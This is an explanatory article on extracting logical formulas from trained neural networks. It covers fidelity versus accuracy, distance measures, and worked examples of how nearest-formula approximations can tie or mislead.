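# Approximating Trained Neural Networks with Logical Formulas, and Why Long or Trivial Formulas Fail as Explanations

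## Formulas, neurons and what extraction produces

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into an output through many small weighted sums. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Rule extraction is the attempt to restate a trained network's behaviour as a logical formula that a person can read, such as "A and (B or not C)". Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models From Trained Neural Networks*, set the goal of producing a description that people can understand and that still comes close to the network's predictions.

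Craven wrote about networks with hundreds or thousands of weights. Even at that size, no single weight means much on its own, because the effect of one input depends on the values of the others. A list of the weights is little help to a doctor checking a diagnostic network before trusting it, or to a scientist looking for an unknown regularity in it.

A formula can meet one half of Craven's goal without meeting the other. It may agree with the network on every input but contain a million symbols. It may also be very short and agree on almost every input for an uninteresting reason. For example, if a network flags one patient in a hundred, the formula "never flag" agrees with it on 99% of patients.

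### The vocabulary of formulas

A Boolean function takes a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs and returns a yes or a no, with 1 standing for yes (true) and 0 for no (false). For example, a bank might consider three facts about an applicant: J (has a job), G (has a guarantor) and D (has debts). The bank's rule, "J and (G or not D)", is a Boolean function of those inputs. Its truth table lists the output for every combination of inputs, so it has 2^3 = 8 rows, and the table for a function of n inputs has 2^n. Two formulas with the same truth table express the same function, even if they are written differently.

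A literal is a variable or its negation, such as J or "not D". A term is one or more literals joined by "and", such as "J and not D". A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is one or more terms joined by "or". In DNF, the bank's rule is "(J and G) or (J and not D)". The length of a formula is the number of literals in it, counting repeats. The bank's rule has length 3 as first written and length 4 in DNF, though both versions mean the same thing.

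An M-of-N rule is true when at least M of N listed literals are true. For example, "at least two of J, G, not D" is slightly looser than the bank's rule, because it also admits an applicant with no job who has a guarantor and no debts. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, point out that this form covers both ordinary connectives, since the rule is a plain "and" when M equals N and a plain "or" when M equals 1. For values of M in between, the rule can be much shorter than the equivalent DNF, so a formula's length depends a good deal on which connectives are allowed. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules From Trained Neural Networks*, give the example of "at least two of five". The M-of-N rule lists five literals, while the DNF needs ten terms of two literals each, or twenty literals in all. Similarly,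 "at least five of ten" needs 252 terms and 1,260 literals in DNF.

### From a neuron to a formula

A network consists of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x1, ..., xn by weights w1, ..., wn, adds the products and a constant b called the bias, and passes the sum

z = w1·x1 + ... + wn·xn + b

through a fixed activation function. Three activation functions matter most here.

- A threshold, or step, outputs 1 if z is at least 0 and outputs 0 otherwise.
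- A sigmoid outputs 1/(1 + e^(-z)), a smooth S-shaped version of the threshold. It gives 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.007 at z = -5 and about 0.993 at z = 5.
- A clipped line outputs clip(z) = min(1, max(0, z)), which is z itself between 0 and 1, and the nearer of those two limits outside that range.

Many modern networks use a fourth, the ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) and so has a floor but no ceiling.

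Only the threshold always gives a clean yes or no. The others need a cutoff at the network's final output, such as counting anything above 0.5 as yes. With a cutoff in place, every network on yes-or-no inputs has an exact formula. For n inputs there are 2^n possible combinations, and the network assigns one answer to each. The list of those answers is a truth table. To turn it into a DNF, take each row whose output is 1, write the one term that is true in that row and in no other, and connect the terms with "or". (If no row has output 1, the formula is simply "false".) This construction uses only the network's inputs and final answers, so it works even if the neurons inside output fractions.

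*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) explains that in a network of threshold neurons, every neuron receives only 0s and 1s and outputs a 0 or a 1. Each neuron is therefore itself a Boolean function, and the whole network is a circuit of these functions.

The guarantee covers only yes-or-no inputs, so a measurement such as body temperature first has to become a statement like "above 38 degrees". *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes this conversion as a typical requirement of these methods. The guarantee also sets no useful limit on size. If a network with 20 inputs outputs 1 on half the rows of its truth table, the recipe gives 524,288 terms of 20 literals each. Some will merge, but there is no guarantee that many will. Having an exact formula also does not distinguish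 one network from another, since every network the guarantee covers has one. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (2025) proves that each of the 2^(2^B) Boolean functions on B inputs is computed by some ReLU network. There are 256 such functions for three inputs and about 4.3 billion for five.

Computers can often avoid the full table. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes a technique that converts threshold networks with hundreds of inputs into Boolean circuits one neuron at a time. A program can then check the circuit for properties of interest, though a person may not be able to read it.

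### One neuron in full

The neuron clip(-x1 + x2 + x3), from *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction Using Łukasiewicz Logics* (Leandro, 2016), has weights -1, 1 and 1 and bias 0. It is small enough to work out by hand but not trivial.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | -x1 + x2 + x3 | Output | How many of "not x1", "x2", "x3" are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
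| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The output is 1 in exactly the rows where the last column is 2 or 3. So on yes-or-no inputs, the neuron outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the conditions "not x1", "x2" and "x3" are true.

This is because the literal "not x1" has the value 1 - x1, so -x1 equals that value minus 1. If k is the number of true literals among the three, the weighted sum is k - 1. Clipping turns the possible values -1, 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 0, 1 and 1.

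For the DNF, the row-by-row recipe gives four terms of three literals, a length of 12. Most of that is redundant. The second and third rows of output 1, for example, differ only in x3, so the two terms merge into "not x1 and x2". Merging wherever possible leaves

(not x1 and x2) or (not x1 and x3) or (x2 and x3),

with three terms and six literals. The M-of-N rule needs three. Leandro presents the neuron as one that no string of "and"s alone or "or"s alone can match, so anyone who insists on such a shape has to accept an approximation.

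Quite different weights can produce the same function. Shi and colleagues describe a threshold neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15·A + 0.95·B - 1.05·C is at least 0.52. Its truth table is the one above, with C in place of x1, A in place of x2 and B in place of x3. Extraction works best in cases like this, where the formula can leave out the exact decimals because they don't affect any of the eight rows.

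The two neurons differ on fractional inputs. If all three inputs are 0.5, the clipped neuron outputs 0.5, but the two-valued formula's truth table has no row for that case. Łukasiewicz logic can represent it because its truth values range from 0 to 1.

### Fidelity is not accuracy

A formula that only roughly matches a network can be judged by its fidelity and its accuracy. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the formula gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share on which an answer matches the true label, such as whether a patient was in fact ill. Fidelity can rise while accuracy falls, and vice versa.

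Suppose a network gives yes-or-no answers on 100 test cases and gets 90 right. One formula agrees with it on all 100, so its fidelity is 100 percent and its accuracy is 90 percent. A second formula agrees on 92 cases and disagrees on eight that the network got wrong, so its fidelity is 92 percent and its accuracy is 98 percent. A third also agrees on 92 cases, but it disagrees on eight that the network got right, so its accuracy is 82 percent. The second and third formulas therefore have the same fidelity but different accuracies. Fidelity does limit how much a formula's accuracy can differ from the network's. With yes-or-no answers, the difference can be no larger than the share of cases on which they disagree.

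Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, described a fidelity-accuracy dilemma and attributed it to a confusion of purposes. Someone who uses the network only to find a good, readable classifier should care about accuracy and ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should do the reverse. If the goal is understanding, an extracted formula that is more accurate than the network is a bad sign, because it must disagree with the network on some inputs. At the other extreme, the complete rule lists in *NN2Rules* (2022) always agree with the network, so they have the same test accuracy.

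Towell and Shavlik's measurements on DNA data show that extracted rules can agree with a network on most examples but reproduce few of its mistakes. One task was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous stretches out of a sequence. On the training examples, their M-of-N rules agreed with the network 93 percent of the time. Agreement was 95 percent where the network was correct, but only 31 percent where it was wrong. On a second task, recognising the sites where a gene's expression begins, agreement was 98 percent where the network was correct and 10 percent where it was wrong. The splice-junction numbers imply that the network erred on only a few percent of those examples, so the 31 percent figure rests on few cases. Still, a person who reads the rules to find the network's mistakes would miss most of them, and the overall figure of 93 percent does not reveal this.

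### Reading weights or asking for answers

The two main kinds of method for extracting a formula from a trained network are called "decompositional" and "pedagogical". Decompositional methods derive a formula for each neuron from its weights. Pedagogical methods run the network on a set of inputs and fit a formula to the outputs, without using the network's internal structure. Some methods combine the two.

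Craven uses a threshold neuron to show how to read a formula from weights. The neuron has five inputs with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and -4 and a bias of -9, and it outputs 1 when the total is above 0. Suppose x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false. The total is then at least 6 + 4 - 9 = 1, whatever x3 and x4 are, so "x1 and x2 and not x5" guarantees an output of 1. Dropping any literal breaks the guarantee. Two more terms pass the same test, "x1 and x2 and x3" and "x1 and x3 and not x5", and the "or" of all three is the neuron's exact formula. A shorter equivalent is "x1, and at least two of x2, x3, not x5", which contains the same two-out-of-three pattern seen earlier.

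If a network has a hidden layer (neurons between the inputs and the output), the method finds a formula for each neuron in the same way, then substitutes the hidden neurons' formulas into the output's. If the output is "h1 or h2", h1 is "x1 and x2" and h2 is "not x3", the network's formula is "(x1 and x2) or not x3". Alexander and Mozer worked neuron by neuron in this way on networks of sigmoid neurons. But a hidden sigmoid neuron may output 0.6, which is neither true nor false. Towell and Shavlik assume that trained neurons output values close to 0 or 1, and treat them as switches. Where this assumption fails, a formula read from the weights can be wrong about the network.

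TREPAN, the method that Craven and his doctoral adviser Jude Shavlik introduced, takes the second route. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* describes how the program queries the network and grows a decision tree, a branching series of questions, that approximates the network's answers. A tree of yes-or-no questions converts easily to a DNF, since each path that ends in "yes" is one term.

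Testing every possible input takes eight queries for the three-input neuron clip(-x1 + x2 + x3) and 32 for Craven's five-input neuron. Towell and Shavlik's network for the gene-expression task takes 57 positions of DNA as input, with four possible letters at each, which makes about 2 × 10^34 possible inputs. A querying method can try only a tiny sample of these, so its fidelity is an estimate that depends on how the sample was chosen. Querying works on any model because it doesn't require access to the model's internals, but Liu and colleagues note that the resulting formula may not reflect what the individual neurons do.

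### A short history

Zhou traces the field to the connectionist expert systems that Stephen Gallant devised at the end of the 1980s, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first extraction method to 1988. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, had already described MACIE, a program that stored its knowledge as a matrix of whole-number weights and justified its conclusions with if-then rules, although the matrix contained no such rules. In the early 1990s Towell and Shavlik used KBANN to translate an expert's rough rules into a network, trained the network on examples, and then extracted corrected rules from it. Many other methods followed. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle classified them in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), which also set the standard criteria of fidelity, accuracy,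 comprehensibility (in practice, the number and size of the rules) and consistency between training runs. Interest then faded, possibly along with interest in neural networks generally, and returned with deep learning. El Mekkaoui and colleagues count 81 methods, most of them suited to shallow networks, though newer ones such as DeepRED and ECLAIRE handle many layers. *ERIC* (2020) applied extraction to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, extended the clipped neurons of the earlier work to deeper networks with shortcut connections between layers.

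## What it means for a formula to be nearest

An exact formula for a network is often too long to use, so most extraction methods look for a shorter one that approximates the network, and several are presented as finding the nearest one. "Nearest" has a definite meaning only once someone specifies how to measure distance, which inputs to measure it on, and which formulas are candidates.

Given a network f and an allowed class of formulas, the nearest formula is the g in that class that minimizes the distance d(f, g). *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018), a paper on testing whether a function depends on only a few of its inputs, defines d as the probability that f and g differ on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The distance from f to a class is then the distance from f to the class's closest member. Work on rule extraction uses at least three other distances.

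### Four distances

Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, compare a neuron's weights with a template for each M-of-N rule, which holds the weights and bias of an ideal neuron for that rule. Inputs listed in the rule get the weight p or -p, all others get 0, and the bias is a fixed multiple of p. They choose the best-fitting p for each template, then pick the template with the smallest Euclidean distance to the actual weights and bias. For example, the threshold neuron from the previous section has weights 1.15, 0.95 and -1.05 and bias -0.52. The template for "at least two of A, B, not C" is (p, p, -p, -0.5p). The best p is about 1.05, and the remaining squared distance is only 0.6% of the squared length of the weight vector.

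This distance does not measure how much the neuron's outputs change. A threshold neuron with weights 1 and 1 and bias -0.99 computes "x1 or x2". Moving the bias by 0.02, to -1.01, makes it compute "x1 and x2", which changes the output on two of the four rows of the truth table. Raising both weights from 1 to 10 while keeping the bias at -0.99 moves the neuron by nearly 13 but changes none of its outputs.

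Tsukimoto's 2002 patent, *Method, apparatus and storage medium configured to analyze predictive accuracy*, compares outputs instead. It sums (f_i - g_i)² over every row i of the truth table, where f_i is the neuron's output and g_i is the formula's. This sum ignores how often each row occurs, so an impossible row, such as one describing a retired newborn, counts as much as any other.

In *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Fuzzy Logics*, Leandro (2018) compares fuzzy formulas by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal steps and averaging the absolute difference |f - g| over every combination of those values. This mean absolute error also treats all combinations alike, and it doesn't show how the error is spread, so 0.125 can mean a completely wrong answer on one row in eight or an error of one eighth on every row. In the 2026 extension, Leandro reports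 exp(-error) instead, so that 1 means identical. Since outputs lie between 0 and 1, that score never falls below 0.37, even for a formula that is completely wrong on every row.

The fourth distance is the share of examples on which the formula and the network disagree, or one minus the fidelity. Craven and Shavlik measure it on test examples held out from training. It ignores inputs that are not in the data and how close the network's output is to its cutoff, since outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as yes.

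If the network outputs only 0 and 1, and all rows of the truth table are equally common, the last three distances all equal the share of rows on which the formula is wrong. That share can mislead when the network rarely outputs 1. Chen, Pires and colleagues (2026), in *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error*, therefore divide the number of wrong rows by the number of rows where f is true. For example, a term of ten literals is true on one row in 1,024, and dropping one literal adds a second true row. The ordinary distance between the two terms is about 0.001, but the relative distance is 1.

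### Why the nearest formula rounds at 0.5

With squared difference as the distance and no limit on length, rounding each output at 0.5 gives the nearest formula. The short proof follows Tsukimoto's argument.

- The total distance is the sum of (f_i - g_i)² over all rows, and each g_i is 0 or 1.
- Every list of 0s and 1s is the truth table of some DNF, so each g_i can be chosen without regard to the others. Minimising the sum therefore means minimising each part separately.
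- Choosing g_i = 1 costs (1 - f_i)², and choosing g_i = 0 costs f_i².
- The difference (1 - f_i)² - f_i² equals 1 - 2f_i, which is negative exactly when f_i is above 0.5. So 1 is the better choice above 0.5, 0 is better below it, and at exactly 0.5 they tie.

One of Tsukimoto's neurons has the output S(2.51x - 4.80y - 0.83), where S is the sigmoid. For (x, y) = (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the outputs are about 0.30, 0.00, 0.84 and 0.04. Rounding gives 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the nearest formula is "x and not y". Most of the error comes from rounding 0.30 to 0 at (0,0).

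Making some rows more common than others doesn't change the result. If row i occurs with probability p_i, its part of the sum becomes p_i(f_i - g_i)², and the better choice of g_i is the same as before. If the row never occurs, either choice works equally well. The distribution matters when a limit on the formulas means that getting one row right requires getting another wrong.

The cutoff depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a wrong yes counts four times as much as a wrong no. Then 1 is the better choice only when 4(1 - f_i)² is less than f_i², and the cutoff moves to 2/3. Tsukimoto notes that a distance between probability distributions may also need a cutoff other than 0.5. Rounding a full truth table is slow when there are many inputs, so *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks* (Tsukimoto, 1997) gives a faster approximate procedure.

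### Three formulas that tie

Take again the neuron clip(-x1 + x2 + x3), or "at least two of not x1, x2, x3", and suppose that each variable may appear only once in the formula. No such formula matches the neuron exactly. Leandro derives three candidates:

- x3 or (not x1 and x2)
- x3 and (not x1 or x2)
- not x1 and (x2 or x3)

Each of Leandro's three candidates is wrong on one row in eight, so each has a distance of 0.125, and no formula in this class does better. Swapping the roles of the three literals gives three more formulas with the same distance. The candidates also tie when the truth values are finer. If the inputs can be 0, 0.5 or 1, there are 27 combinations, and each candidate's errors add up to 3.5, an average of 0.13. Leandro tried several finer grids, and the three candidates tied on every one.

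Candidate formulas do not always tie. Leandro also considers a neuron that outputs 1 when at least four of five literals are true. The candidates for this neuron differ in error, and the best is wrong on three of the 32 rows of the truth table.

The tie matters because the tied formulas have quite different meanings. Let x1 stand for D (has debts), x2 for G (has a guarantor) and x3 for J (has a job), as in the earlier loan example, and let an output of 1 mean the bank grants the loan. Suppose three readers each receive one of the formulas and learn that it matches the network on seven of the eight rows.

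| Formula | What its reader concludes | Applicant on whom it is wrong | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| J or (not D and G) | A job is enough | Job and debts, no guarantor | No |
| J and (not D or G) | A job is necessary | Guarantor, no job, no debts | Yes |
| not D and (G or J) | Debts rule out a loan | Debts, guarantor and job | Yes |

All three conclusions are false of the network, because no single fact is enough to get a loan, necessary for one, or disqualifying. The formulas also disagree about two applicants who both have debts and a job, only one of whom has a guarantor. The top formula predicts that both will get a loan, and the bottom one predicts that neither will. Only the middle formula is right about both, but it is wrong about an applicant who has a guarantor, no job and no debts. Each formula agrees with the network 87.5% of the time, but anyone who reads it as a description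 of the bank's policy would still be misled.

### How the inputs choose the winner

The tie depends on all eight kinds of applicant being equally common. Suppose three banks use this network but have different customers and, for simplicity, that debts, guarantors and jobs are independent. Each formula's error is then the share of applicants in the one row it gets wrong. At the North bank, for example, the share with debts and a job but no guarantor is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 38.4%.

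| Bank | Debts | Guarantor | Job | Error of J or (not D and G) | Error of J and (not D or G) | Error of not D and (G or J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60% | 20% | 80% | 38.4% | **1.6%** | 9.6% |
| South | 40% | 80% | 20% | **1.6%** | 38.4% | 6.4% |
| East | 20% | 20% | 40% | 6.4% | 9.6% | **1.6%** |

Each bank now has a single nearest formula, with a fidelity of 98.4%, even when the candidates include every formula that uses each variable at most once. Although the network is the same at all three banks, North's analysts would report that a job is necessary for a loan, South's that a job is enough, and East's that debts rule out a loan.

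How common each fact is may not determine which formula is nearest. If half of all applicants have debts, half have a guarantor and half have a job, independently, the formulas are each wrong on 12.5% of applicants. If the proportions stay the same but the people with a guarantor are exactly the people with a job, the two formulas that begin with J are never wrong, while "not D and (G or J)" is wrong on a quarter of applicants. This matters for methods that generate extra inputs. Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN fills in each feature of an extra query from that feature's own frequencies in the training data, which loses most dependencies between features. Their fidelity figures come from real test examples, so the tree is grown partly on one distribution and tested on another.

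Tsukimoto goes further and measures error only on rows that occur in the training data. In one example, a neuron has output S(3·x1 + 4·x2 + 2·x3 - 1) and the data contain three rows, 000, 100 and 110. Over the full table, the nearest formula is "x1 or x2 or x3". On those three rows, "x1" alone matches perfectly, though it is wrong on three of the five others. Using "x1" is a welcome simplification if those five rows can never occur, but a mistake otherwise.

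### How the distance and the allowed formulas choose the winner

Even when all rows are equally common, a different distance measure can break the tie. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) describes neurons in image networks with formulas over concepts, such as "(cat or car) and white". It scores each formula by intersection over union, which is the number of places where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. In the loan example, the network answers yes on four of the eight rows. "J or (not D and G)" is true on those four and one other, so it scores 4/5. Each of the other two formulas is true on three of the four and nowhere else, so it scores 3/4. The first formula wins because a missed yes lowers the score slightly more than an extra yes does.

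La Rosa and Gilpin also build formulas by adding one concept at a time with "or", "and" or "and not". No formula built that way is equivalent to "J and (not D or G)", so that formula was never a candidate. Earlier work used beam search, which keeps only a few promising candidates at each step and so can miss the best one. When concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the formulas it found were not the best in their class, so "nearest" in those cases meant the nearest formula the search had found.

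Limiting which variables may appear can also create ties. *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (2021) shows that, when all rows count equally, averaging the network's output over the forbidden variables and rounding the result gives the nearest function. If the bank's analysts may not mention debts, the average is 0 for applicants with neither a guarantor nor a job, 1 for those with both, and 0.5 for those with exactly one of the two. Since 0.5 can round either way, "G", "J", "G and J" and "G or J" all tie, each wrong on two of the eight rows.

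Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove a general version of the point about inputs. They study methods that explain a network near one input, mostly with simple linear models, and show that eight popular ones differ only in the neighbourhood of inputs and the measure of error they use. They then prove that however good such an explanation is in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the network and the whole class of allowed explanations. They conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile.

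The theorem is uninformative when the class contains the network, because the distance to the nearest formula is then zero. If the class includes M-of-N rules, for example, "at least two of not D, G, J" is exact for North, South and East. So when the nearest formula changes with the customers, it makes sense to check whether a slightly richer class contains an exact one.

### Neuron by neuron, or the whole network

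Composing the nearest formula for each neuron does not necessarily give the nearest formula for the whole network.

Suppose the East bank adds a second layer to pick out successful applicants who have debts. The hidden neuron h is the loan neuron, and the output neuron is clip(h + D - 1), which means "h and D" on yes-or-no inputs. An applicant with debts needs both a guarantor and a job to get the loan, so the whole network computes "D and G and J". Substituting each candidate for h gives the following results.

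- "not D and (G or J)" is the nearest formula for the hidden neuron at this bank, with an error of 1.6%. Substituting it gives "D and not D and (G or J)", which is never true and so misses every applicant the network picks out.
- "J or (not D and G)", with an error of 6.4%, turns into "D and J", which is wrong on the same 6.4%.
- "J and (not D or G)" has the largest error of the three for the hidden neuron, 9.6%. Substituting it gives "D and J and G", which is exactly right.

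Of the three formulas, the one that approximates the hidden neuron worst is the best approximation of the whole network. It is wrong only about people without debts, and the output neuron outputs "no" for them regardless of the hidden neuron's value. A distance measured at the hidden neuron does not reflect this.

Rounding fractional outputs can also make the composed formula wrong, even when each hidden neuron has its nearest formula. Tsukimoto's patent includes a network with four hidden neurons that has learned "x or y, but not both". When both inputs are 0, the hidden neurons output between about 0.25 and 0.30. Rounding all four to 0 lowers the final output from 0.35 to 0.10, but both values mean no, so the answer doesn't change. If the output bias were -1.5 instead of -2.19, the real network would output 0.52 for those inputs and the rounded one 0.18, so the composed formula would give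 the wrong answer.

If every hidden neuron outputs 0 or 1 and the output neuron's formula is exact, the composed formula can be wrong only where some hidden formula is wrong. Its error is therefore at most the sum of the hidden formulas' errors. For twenty hidden neurons with an error of 5% each, that limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Leandro's 2026 procedure also replaces neurons one at a time, and its similarity scores apply to individual neurons, so the final formula's fidelity must be measured separately on the whole network.

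Alexander and Mozer treat a small best-fitting p as a warning that a neuron's outputs are not close to 0 or 1. For a network that diagnosed breast tumours, they extracted the hidden neurons' rules, briefly retrained the output neuron, and then extracted its rule.

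## Reading Boolean formulas from a neuron's weights

Rounding a truth table row by row is too slow for a neuron with many inputs, but the weights make a faster method possible. Switching an input from 0 to 1 never lowers the neuron's output if that input's weight is positive, and never raises it if the weight is negative. It is therefore easy to find the row on which a proposed term does worst, and checking that row can determine the result for millions of others.

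### Testing the worst case

Tsukimoto's 1997 algorithm builds a DNF from terms that are true only on rows where the neuron outputs at least 0.5. No other term can belong to the nearest formula, because that formula is true only on those rows. To test "x1 and not x2", for example, the algorithm fixes x1 at 1 and x2 at 0, then sets every other input to the value that lowers the output most, which is 0 for a positive weight and 1 for a negative one. If the output is still at least 0.5, the algorithm adds the term to the formula.

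The search starts with short terms:

1. Test every single literal.
2. Test every pair of literals, skipping any pair that contains a literal that has already passed. If x1 is enough on its own, "x1 and x2" adds nothing.
3. Go on to terms of three literals, then four, up to a preset size, again skipping any term that contains a shorter one that passed.
4. Join the terms that passed with "or".

Tsukimoto's patent gives the example of a neuron with output S(0.6·x1 + 0.2·x2 + 0.2·x3 + 0.2·x4 + 0.05·x5 - 0.5). Since S(0) = 0.5, the output is above 0.5 only when the sum inside S is positive, so a term passes if its sum is positive with all other inputs off. The sum for x1 is 0.1, so x1 passes. No other single literal passes, and the best pair without x1 reaches only -0.1. Among the triples without x1, "x2 and x3 and x4" passes with a sum of 0.1, while "x2 and x3 and x5" fails with -0.05. The resulting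 formula, "x1 or (x2 and x3 and x4)", is correct for all 32 input combinations.

Limiting the number of literals per term makes the number of terms to test grow polynomially with the number of inputs, rather than exponentially, as it can without a limit. If the algorithm tries each input only in the direction its weight favours, a neuron with 100 inputs has 166,750 candidate terms of up to three literals, while its full truth table has about 10^30 rows. However, the limit may make the formula incomplete. In the example above, a limit of two literals would leave just "x1", which is wrong on the two rows where x1 is off and x2, x3 and x4 are all on.

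The limit can make the formula miss rows where the neuron outputs 1, but it can't make the formula output 1 where the neuron outputs 0, because every term has passed its worst case. This guarantee doesn't carry over to the next layer. If the output neuron gives this neuron a negative weight, a missed 1 in this neuron's formula can become a false 1 in the output.

The version in the patent is looser than the basic test. It takes the worst case only over the inputs with the largest weights and uses the average for the rest, and it considers only rows that occur in the training data. It adds inputs, largest weights first, as long as the formula's error keeps falling. Tsukimoto's reason is that small weights behave like noise and make the formulas more complex and less accurate. Tsukimoto may well be right, but a term that passes on average can fail on particular rows, so the one-sided guarantee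 no longer holds.

Tsukimoto tried the method on the 1984 voting records of 232 members of the US Congress, using networks that predicted a member's party from 16 votes. A network with three hidden neurons gave a formula that classifies a member as a Democrat if they voted against a freeze on physicians' fees, or if they voted for the budget resolution, against a ban on anti-satellite tests and for a cut to a synthetic fuels programme. Each neuron was limited to two literals, but combining neurons could produce a term of three. The formula classified 98.3% of members correctly, and since the network classified all of them correctly, the formula's fidelity to the network is also 98.3%. Liu and colleagues later found that the vote on physicians' fees alone gives 96.9% accuracy, so adding the other three literals correctly classifies only about three more members.

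The second test was to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Tsukimoto's formula classified a mushroom as edible if it had broad gills and smelled of almond, anise or nothing. The patent reports an accuracy of 98.5% on 4,062 mushrooms, but Liu and colleagues report 95.6% on the same number and 94.5% on a fuller set of 5,644. The gill condition lowered accuracy on the fuller set. C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from data, produced the formula without it, and that version was 98.7% accurate.

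### Fitting weight templates

Alexander and Mozer's 1994 method picks the M-of-N rule whose template is nearest to the neuron's weights, rather than building a formula term by term. M-of-N rules suit this approach because each is itself a simple neuron. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020), which attempts to revive these rules, describes each as having weights of 0 or 1 and a threshold of M. It also warns that a separate rule for each input pattern would amount to a large lookup table.

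The obstacle is the number of possible M-of-N rules, which is 2k·3^(k-1) for a neuron with k inputs, or 393,660 for ten inputs and over 46 billion for twenty. Alexander and Mozer avoid testing most of them by coding false as -1 rather than 0. For any given M and N, they then need to test only one template, which lists the N inputs with the largest absolute weights and negates those with negative weights. Its bias is c·p, where c = N + 1 - 2M, and the method can skip the template if c and the neuron's actual bias have opposite signs. That leaves 30 templates for ten inputs and 110 for twenty.

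The value of p that brings a template closest to the neuron is

p = (sum of the listed weights, ignoring sign, + c·b) / (N + c²),

where b is the neuron's bias. Suppose a neuron has weights 5.1, 4.7, -4.9 and 0.6 and bias 0.4. Four inputs allow 216 M-of-N rules, but only six templates need testing. The leftover error in the table is the squared distance from the template to the neuron, as a share of the squared length of the neuron's weights and bias.

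| Rule | Best p | Leftover error |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5.10 | 64% |
| x1 or not x3 | 3.47 | 50% |
| x1 or x2 or not x3 | 2.21 | 53% |
| At least two of x1, x2, not x3 | 4.90 | 0.8% |
| x1 or x2 or not x3 or x4 | 1.27 | 71% |
| At least two of x1, x2, not x3, x4 | 3.14 | 32% |

One template is clearly the nearest, and it happens to match the neuron on every row. In other cases, several templates might have errors of 30 or 40%, and the method would still return the nearest, so the error is worth reporting along with the rule.

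Some neurons compute functions that no single M-of-N rule can express, so Alexander and Mozer also allow an M-of-N rule with extra literals joined by "or" or by "and". This raises the number of templates to 150 for ten inputs and 1,250 for twenty. On a version of the voting data, the most common rule they obtained combined at least five of six specific votes with the vote on physicians' fees. On members held out from training, their rules were right 95.9% of the time and the networks 95.7%.

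The method did especially well on an artificial problem in which the correct formula is "exactly two of six attributes have their first value". One hidden neuron learned "at least two", the other learned "at least three", and the output neuron learned "the first but not the second". Written out, the combined formula has 12 literals. A DNF for "exactly two of six" needs 15 terms of six literals each, or 90 literals in total, because no two terms can merge.

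It did less well on Towell and Shavlik's task of finding where a gene's expression begins in DNA. Alexander and Mozer extracted a single rule that checks for at least five of 13 particular letters at particular positions. The rule was right on 87.6% of test cases and the network on 94.2%, so the two must disagree on at least 6.6% of them. Towell and Shavlik had reported 93 to 96% on the same task, but their rules included weighted sums of several counts. Alexander and Mozer argue that such rules can be too detailed for a person to reason about, and that someone may reasonably prefer the nearest simple rule to a precise mathematical description. This is fair as long as the person also learns how often the simple rule is wrong.

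### Nested formulas, majority rules and splits

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues is exact for a single threshold neuron. It first rewrites the neuron so that every weight is positive and the weights run from largest to smallest. Take the neuron that outputs 1 when 3·x1 - 5·x2 + 6·x3 ≥ 5. Since "not x2" has the value 1 - x2, the part -5·x2 equals 5·(not x2) - 5. Moving the -5 to the other side and sorting gives

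6·x3 + 5·(not x2) + 3·x1 ≥ 10.

The algorithm then looks for a nested formula, in which each input appears at most once and each bracketed part contains the next. It examines the literal with the largest weight.

- If that weight reaches the threshold alone, the formula starts with this literal and "or". The algorithm continues with the other literals and the same threshold.
- If the other weights together fall short of the threshold, the formula starts with this literal and "and". The algorithm subtracts the literal's weight from the threshold and continues with the others.
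- If neither holds, no nested formula exists, as Liu and colleagues prove.

In the example, the weights of "not x2" and x1 add up to 5 + 3 = 8, which is below the threshold of 10, so x3 is required and the formula starts with "x3 and". Subtracting x3's weight of 6 lowers the threshold to 4. The weight of "not x2" is enough to reach 4, but the weight of x1 is not, so the result is "x3 and not x2".

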